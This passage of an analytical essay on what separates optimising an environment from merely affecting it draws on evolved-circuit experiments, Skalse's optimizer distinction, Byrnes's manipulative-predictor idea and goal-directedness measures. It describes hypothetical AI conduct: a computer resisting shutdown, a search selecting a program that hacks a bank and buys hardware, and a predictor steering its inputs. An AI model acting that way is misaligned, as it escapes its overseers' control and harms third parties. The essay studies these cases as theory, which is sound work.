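The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked within about five degrees of 31.2 °C, the range in which it had evolved, but its output was no longer steady for both tones at 23.5 °C or 43.0 °C. When Thompson loaded the final configurations onto another 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the score of the previous best fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance. He suspected that the circuit might fail on another chip of the same type, but the paper reports no test of this.

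### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar experiment in which a circuit picked up signals from outside. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular rate. The target was 25,000 times a second. A genetic algorithm could connect ten transistors in different ways using programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

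A working oscillator was very unlikely to arise by chance, so Layzell gave some credit for any strong output, even noise. Some circuits scored highly without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell think these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals were stable enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

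In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when the oscilloscope measuring them was unplugged. Current had been flowing through the oscilloscope to reach zero volts. In a simulation, the circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which confirmed the explanation. The circuit board alone was not a working circuit, so drawing the inner boundary around it, as would be natural, would wrongly treat the oscilloscope as part of the environment.

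Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio in the same way. A simulation's designer has to decide in advance how a circuit can interact with its surroundings, and would have had no reason to include radio waves from other computers. Observers who choose the variables for an effect set face the same difficulty.

### Which way the influence runs

Both experiments mainly show how surroundings affect a circuit. Temperature changed the output of Thompson's circuit, and radio waves changed Layzell's, but neither researcher measured what the circuits did to the laboratory. Their results are therefore closer to the example of the forecaster who depends on the weather than to that of a program that blows a fuse.

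However, if Bird and Layzell's explanation of the radio is correct, the nearby computers changed the output of another circuit through the air, just by running. Heat, timing and radio emission can all act as side channels.

### How far a guarantee reaches

Someone who asks what `pack` changes when it runs can get several correct answers:

| Level of description | What changes | What the description relies on |
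|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm** | nothing | nothing physical |
| **Language with an empty effect set** | nothing outside the function | a compiler and a loader that enforce the rules |
| **Processor** | bytes in memory | transistors that behave as 0s and 1s |
| **Physics** | electric charges, heat and radio waves | the laws of nature |

A guarantee about effects therefore holds only for a particular layer. In a language with an effect system, `pack` has no effects as the language defines them, but running it still changes the state of the processor.

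One reply is that good engineering makes the leaks between layers small enough to ignore. Thompson explains how designers achieve this. They divide a system into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts interact, and repeat this at larger and larger scales. They also keep transistors near one of two extremes, which stand for 0 and 1, and avoid arrangements in which this would fail. His experiment deliberately did without such restrictions, so it doesn't show that ordinary computers depend as much on stray physical influences.

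The reply is right for most purposes. A seller doesn't need to know about a billionth of a joule, and an effect set with sensible variables and a reasonable threshold would leave it out. The language's guarantee is more useful to the seller than a list of physical effects, because it rules out damage to the accounts without requiring a description of every molecule of air.

But a small leak can grow while the guarantee from `pack`'s type and empty effect set stays the same. With 50 items instead of three, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ combinations. If `pack` still overwrites 64 bits for each combination, and each bit releases a billion times Landauer's bound, it gives off about 210,000 joules, enough to heat half a litre of water from freezing to boiling.

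A leak too small for a designer to notice can also matter if something selects for its results. The genetic algorithms in both experiments favoured any configuration that scored well, whatever the physical cause. In Layzell's experiment, the algorithm therefore favoured circuits that picked up faint radio signals, although he had asked for an oscillator.

Some leaks are large from the start. In the commenter's rig, running any program blows a fuse, even a version of `pack` with an empty effect set. An engineer could fix the wiring, and the language's guarantee would then be a much better description of the effects that matter to the seller. But the code of `pack` doesn't show whether anyone has done so, which supports Skalse's view that one has to examine each case. The participant who said that the leak is never zero may well be right, but the seller can't tell from that whether to expect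 a slightly warmer processor or a blown fuse.

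## What separates optimising an environment from merely affecting it?

If an optimiser's environment is everything it affects, every running program has an environment and changes it. One participant in the discussion of *Two senses of “optimizer”* concluded from this that every optimizer_1 is an optimizer_2.

### The dispute under Skalse's post

One participant distinguished an algorithm A from C(A), the machine process that carries it out, and argued that the machine "optimizes its environment", meaning the matter it is in contact with. On this view, a SAT solver is already an optimizer_2. It seems otherwise only because its designers have put up guardrails and are looking at a small part of the world.

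Another participant replied with the example of a program that looks for the shortest route through a set of cities by making small changes to a route and keeping the ones that shorten it. Running the program changes the world, but they argued that to be an optimizer_2, it would have to "systematically bring about a certain state of the environment". They added that feedback from inside the computer, such as the route's length in this example, rewards only states of the computer.

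The commenter's rig blows the fuse nine times in ten, so it affects the fuse "systematically" in the everyday sense of "regularly". The reply can exclude the fuse only by using the word in a stricter sense.

The same participant described an exception. Suppose an optimiser looks for the program that will produce its answer fastest. One candidate might make the computer emit radio waves that reach a nearby router, use the internet connection to break into a bank account, order better hardware and finish sooner by running on it. The search would then select this program because of its effects outside the computer. To prevent this, the participant suggested judging candidates by a fixed formula that estimates their running time instead of by their actual speed.

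Skalse's post anticipates a related objection, that an optimizer_1 is just an optimiser whose target is inside the computer, an optimizer_2 is one whose target is outside it, and no sharp boundary separates the two. He compares two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from switching it off. The second computer is optimising the state of the machine it runs on, so its target is also inside the computer, yet it is an optimizer_2 and the first is not. The difference is not simply one of power either, since the first may be better at solving linear programs.

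The example shows that the location of the target doesn't separate optimising an environment from merely affecting it. It doesn't explain what does, because it uses the word "tries", which already assumes the distinction.

### A predictor that influences its own data

Under the same post, Byrnes suggested how an optimizer_1 might unexpectedly turn into an optimizer_2. His example, from *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), is a system that learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. He calls its environment interactive if the system's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs or on its internal states.

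Suppose users ask the system to name a promising material for solar cells, and then give it journal articles about whatever it names. Articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, while articles about hematite are clear. Byrnes thinks the system might answer "hematite" because the articles it then receives would be easier to predict.

For example, the system might give pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4, and expect one of 100 equally likely articles after "pyrite" but one of ten after "hematite". The most probable text beginning with "hematite" then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the most probable one beginning with "pyrite" has 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. A system that picks the single most probable text therefore answers "hematite". If it instead adds up the probabilities of all the texts beginning with each answer, it gets 0.6 for pyrite and 0.4 for hematite, so the number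 of articles doesn't affect the result.

A commenter called interstice pointed out that a system with consistent probabilities would have no reason to prefer hematite if it sampled its answers from them. Byrnes agreed that the preference was illogical, but expected practical systems to use shortcuts that sometimes produce it. His case needs several assumptions:

- the environment is interactive, either by design or by accident, for example because radio signals from the computer's memory end up changing its inputs;
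- the system learns about this influence from experience, or works out that it is a program running on a computer;
- it considers longer stretches of text when choosing the next word;
- when it realises that a likely answer leads to unlikely text, it sometimes wrongly lowers its estimate of the answer instead of raising its estimate of the text.

Interstice also doubted that ordinary training would encourage such behaviour. In another of Byrnes's examples, the system interrupts a sentence about EU law with a plea for help, to try to get somebody to feed it zeros, which are easy to predict. The plea is a bad prediction of the next words, so training would make it less likely, whatever came afterwards. Byrnes replied that the plea could still be a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns everywhere, including in the system's own workings. He was describing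 a possible route rather than an observed one, and he labelled the post "brainstorming" and asked readers to test the idea on real language models.

The radio signals may have been affecting the data from the start, but they become a means of optimisation only once the system picks its answers because of what the signals do.

### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski argues that this space can be of two types.

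In selection, the possibilities are explicit. `pack` can try all eight combinations of goods and get an exact weight and price for each, and only the final answer matters. It finds the best of the eight, which we can express as log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

A controller gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't go back and try another path. To say that it hit a small target, we have to decide where else it might have gone. It's less clear what an unoptimised flight would be. The missile also need not represent its goal explicitly.

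Viewed as a selection process, `pack` does not optimise the fuse, because it never compares a blown fuse with an intact one. If we instead treat the running program as a controller whose goal is to blow the fuse, the amount of optimisation we measure depends on the baseline. With the program off, the fuse blows with probability 0.01, so a blown fuse counts as log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, more than twice as much as finding the best bag. With some other program running in the same rig, the probability is 0.9 and the figure falls to about 0.15 bits.

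We therefore can't use selection and control to classify the fuse until we choose a baseline and a goal. Demski says he has no precise formal statement of the distinction, and considers whether it separates kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. A chess program, for instance, selects among moves inside its search but plays each real game only once.

### A tendency that survives disturbance

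Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, gives "systematically" a stricter meaning. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both what does the optimising and what it acts on, so the definition doesn't require a line between them.

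One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by finding the x that minimises (x² − 2)². It starts with x = 1 and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope, which is 4x(x² − 2). The slope at 1 is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and later estimates approach 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates approach 1.414 again. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody overwrote an important variable.

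Flint's program doesn't reach the same answer from every first estimate, although he writes that the estimate can be any number. From −1 it goes to −1.414, and from 30 its estimates swing further and further from zero because the steps are too large for such a steep slope. This fits his more general remark that every basin has a finite extent.

An optimizer_1 can lack this robustness. If somebody overwrites `pack`'s record of the best price so far with £100, no permitted combination can beat it, and `pack` never stores the right answer. So even if we count a program's own memory as its environment, not every optimizer_1 reliably pushes that memory towards a solution.

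Whether the rig is an optimising system depends on how long the power surge lasts. If it lasts only a moment, an electrician can replace the fuse while the program is running and the new one will survive. The rig then has no tendency to return to a blown fuse, much as a bottle cap has no tendency to bring back water that has left the bottle. But if the surge lasts as long as the program runs, most replacements will blow too. The rig then satisfies the definition in the same weak way as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which Flint accepts as an optimising system.

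*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar measure of robustness, the probability that a system recovers from a disturbance of at most a given size. If each new fuse blows with probability 0.9, the rig with the lasting surge would score fairly well on this measure.

We can't tell from Flint's definition whether the program or the wiring is responsible. He thinks such questions often have no answer. He compares asking whether a person's liver is an optimiser, because the person couldn't earn money without it, to asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". But we can at least test whether the choice of program matters by replacing the program, and here it doesn't.

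### Optimisation at a distance

*Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022) considers only systems that steer things far away from themselves. This excludes cases like a rock, where we could draw a line around it, call everything that crosses the line an action, and claim that the rock wants to do whatever it does. "Far away" means that many intermediate steps in a causal model lie between the system and the thing it steers. Somebody planning a party, for example, acts now to influence an event far off in time.

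Most small influences fade over such a distance. Air molecules constantly bump into a person's hair, but these collisions affect distant things only through a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Johnswentworth proposes counting only the information that survives as actions. The position of the inner boundary then matters less. When the destination is far away, it makes little difference whether we draw the boundary around the driver or around the driver and the car.

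One objection is that we can turn any goal for a distant variable X into a goal for the actions A themselves:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)].

Here u(X) is how good the distant outcome is, and u′(A) is how good we should expect it to be after action A. This converts a goal for the outcome into a goal for actions, so the goal of a good party becomes making whichever phone calls give the party the best chance. The reply is that the conversion need not work in reverse, so a rock's supposed goal of doing what it does need not correspond to any goal for something far away. The post leaves it to later posts to show that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't.

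The commenter aysja raised a harder case, in which a person presses different buttons depending on the internal state of a rock. The rock then influences distant things, but aysja thought the person was clearly the optimiser. Johnswentworth replied that the post gives only some necessary conditions. It omits, for example, the requirement that the optimisation be robust to changes in the environment.

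The program in the rig resembles aysja's rock, because the wiring connects it to the fuse as the person connects the rock to the buttons. Requiring distant effects wouldn't exclude the program either, since a neighbour may complain about the blown fuse and the landlord may then send a letter. We would have to use robustness to draw the distinction, but a surge that lasts long enough also has robust effects.

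### Changing the objective

The fuse blows whatever the program's objective is. This suggests a test in which only the objective changes, while the code, hardware and surroundings stay fixed, to see which effects change with it. None of these writers proposes this test, but Flint's concept of retargetability comes close. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while it remains an optimising system. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot move a vase to a different place, but no comparable change will generally send a rolling ball somewhere else.

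Suppose the program in the rig is a heating controller, and we run it with two different targets:

| | Target of 21 degrees | Target of 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Room temperature** | 21 degrees | 18 degrees |
| **Probability that the fuse blows** | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the baseline is an unheated room with the controller off, the effect set includes both the temperature and the fuse, but only the temperature follows the objective.

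To state the test exactly, let g and g′ be two objectives that each give a score to every value of a variable X, and let do(g) mean installing g. The system optimises X, relative to this pair, if

E[g(X) | do(g)] > E[g(X) | do(g′)] and E[g′(X) | do(g′)] > E[g′(X) | do(g)].

In other words, X scores better on each objective when that objective is installed. For the controller, let g be minus the distance from 21 degrees and let g′ be minus the distance from 18 degrees. The score on g is 0 with g installed and −3 with g′ installed, and the reverse holds for g′, so the controller passes.

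To test the fuse, we need a system that can accept an objective about fuses, such as a learning agent. We reward it for a blown fuse in one set of runs and for an intact fuse in another. The surge comes before the agent can act, so the fuse blows with probability 0.9 in both sets. The two sides of each inequality are equal, so the fuse fails the test.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser as a function Ω that takes an objective g as a separate input, along with an amount of optimising power k and an initial distribution p over states of the world. The function returns a new distribution. With no power, the distribution stays the same, so Ω₀(g, p) = p. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and it approaches the highest possible value as k grows without limit.

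The condition for k = 0 also helps us choose the baseline. If p described the rig with everything switched off, a program with no optimising power would still blow the fuse and so break the condition. So p has to include the surge already, which means it should describe the rig with some aimless program running.

The SAT solver's objective is to satisfy its formula. If we change the formula, the printout and the bytes that store the answer change too, but the fuse does not. The test therefore shows what the solver optimises, but whether that makes it an optimizer_2 still depends on which of these things count as its environment.

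### Weak points of the test

A variable can depend on the objective without being optimised. Suppose the surge is gone, but the fuse blows if the computer is under heavy load for more than ten minutes. The solver takes one minute on an easy formula and an hour on a difficult one. Switching to the difficult formula makes the fuse much more likely to blow and makes the processor give off far more heat. Neither formula scores fuses or heat, so the inequalities don't count them as optimised, but an experimenter who only looked for differences would wrongly conclude that they were.

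A better comparison uses objectives of equal difficulty. If we negate one variable everywhere it appears in a formula, we can turn any solution of the old formula into a solution of the new one by flipping that variable's value. Averaged over many formulas, the solver should take about as long on both versions, although a solver that always tries "true" first may be faster on one of them. A lamp that displays the variable's value would still change between the two versions.

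The lamp raises another difficulty, because anything that copies the answer passes the test. If somebody switches the lamp off by hand, the solver doesn't respond, whereas a heating controller responds to an open window. We could therefore also require robustness to disturbances, as Flint does. But this would exclude a system that makes an excellent plan and carries it out without checking the results, which many people would still call an optimizer_2.

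The self-protecting computer is a more serious problem. It would resist being switched off whichever linear program it had to solve, so its staying on doesn't depend on the objective any more than the fuse does. Yet it counted as an optimizer_2 because of this resistance. Money and extra hardware raise the same problem because they help with almost any objective.

We could relax the test by giving the computer an objective that favours being off, such as finishing by midnight with the power off. If the computer had resisted being switched off only to finish its work, it should now let people switch it off. If an engineer had welded the switch in place, the computer would stay on regardless. But we would only think of this objective if we already suspected that the computer protects itself.

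The relaxed test also includes by-products. A robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room might spare the vase if we gave it the objective of protecting vases. This would show that the robot can protect the vase, but not that breaking it served any purpose. We could test for a purpose by checking whether the robot would still break the vase if doing so no longer cleared its way, much as *Discovering Agents* tests for utilities by cutting causal links.

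Finally, we can't always change an objective separately from the code. Flint's square-root program calculates a variable called "objective" but never uses it. If we change the 2 in that calculation to a 3, the program still returns 1.414. To get the square root of three, we have to edit the line that calculates the slope, which is as much part of the method as of the objective.

We can easily change a tabular learning agent's reward, but a cart that has learned to go to the far wall will keep going there until the agent updates its table. Whether the new reward redirects the cart therefore depends on whether we hold the table fixed as part of the code or let the agent learn again. To redirect a tree, as Flint points out, we would have to alter the genetic code in all its cells at once.

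### Inferring the objective from behaviour

If nobody can edit the objective, we can instead ask how well a supposed objective predicts what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For each level of success the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and measure how much better its predictions are than uniform guessing.

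In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best of these policies gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does one that always moves away, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

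MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything its decisions cannot affect. If we treat the solver's output as its decision, its goal-directedness towards a blown fuse is therefore 0. But if we treat running as a decision that the solver always makes, it is 0.69. The measure gives a sensible answer only if we look at the effects of the solver's choosing instead of its running.

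Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour. They think that whether the mouse is goal-directed depends on how we model it. The fuse is a similar case, but if every choice leads to equally good results, the definition gives 0 without further argument, because uniform guessing achieves the only possible level of success.

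Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that reaches some cheese may want that piece, any piece, or simply to stop being hungry. If a SAT solver always finishes within a minute, its objective might be to satisfy the formula, or to satisfy it within an hour. Changing the objective can't distinguish these two either, unless the experiment includes a formula that takes longer than an hour to solve. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

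*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates weak optimisation from weak ability by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. On its scale, 0 is random performance and 1 is full goal-directedness. A model that is bad at measuring blocks may fail to build the tallest possible tower and still score 1, if it does as well as its measurements allow. The scale gives no score for the fuse, because random performance and the best possible performance would be the same.

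*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves towards a goal on a grid with optimal moves, and also tries to decode the agent's internal states. The decoding revealed a coarse map with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. One could similarly look for a representation of the fuse inside a program, and `pack` has none. Such evidence would not be decisive for every system because, as a participant under Skalse's post noted, a system may stumble on an effective way to influence its environment without a good model of it.
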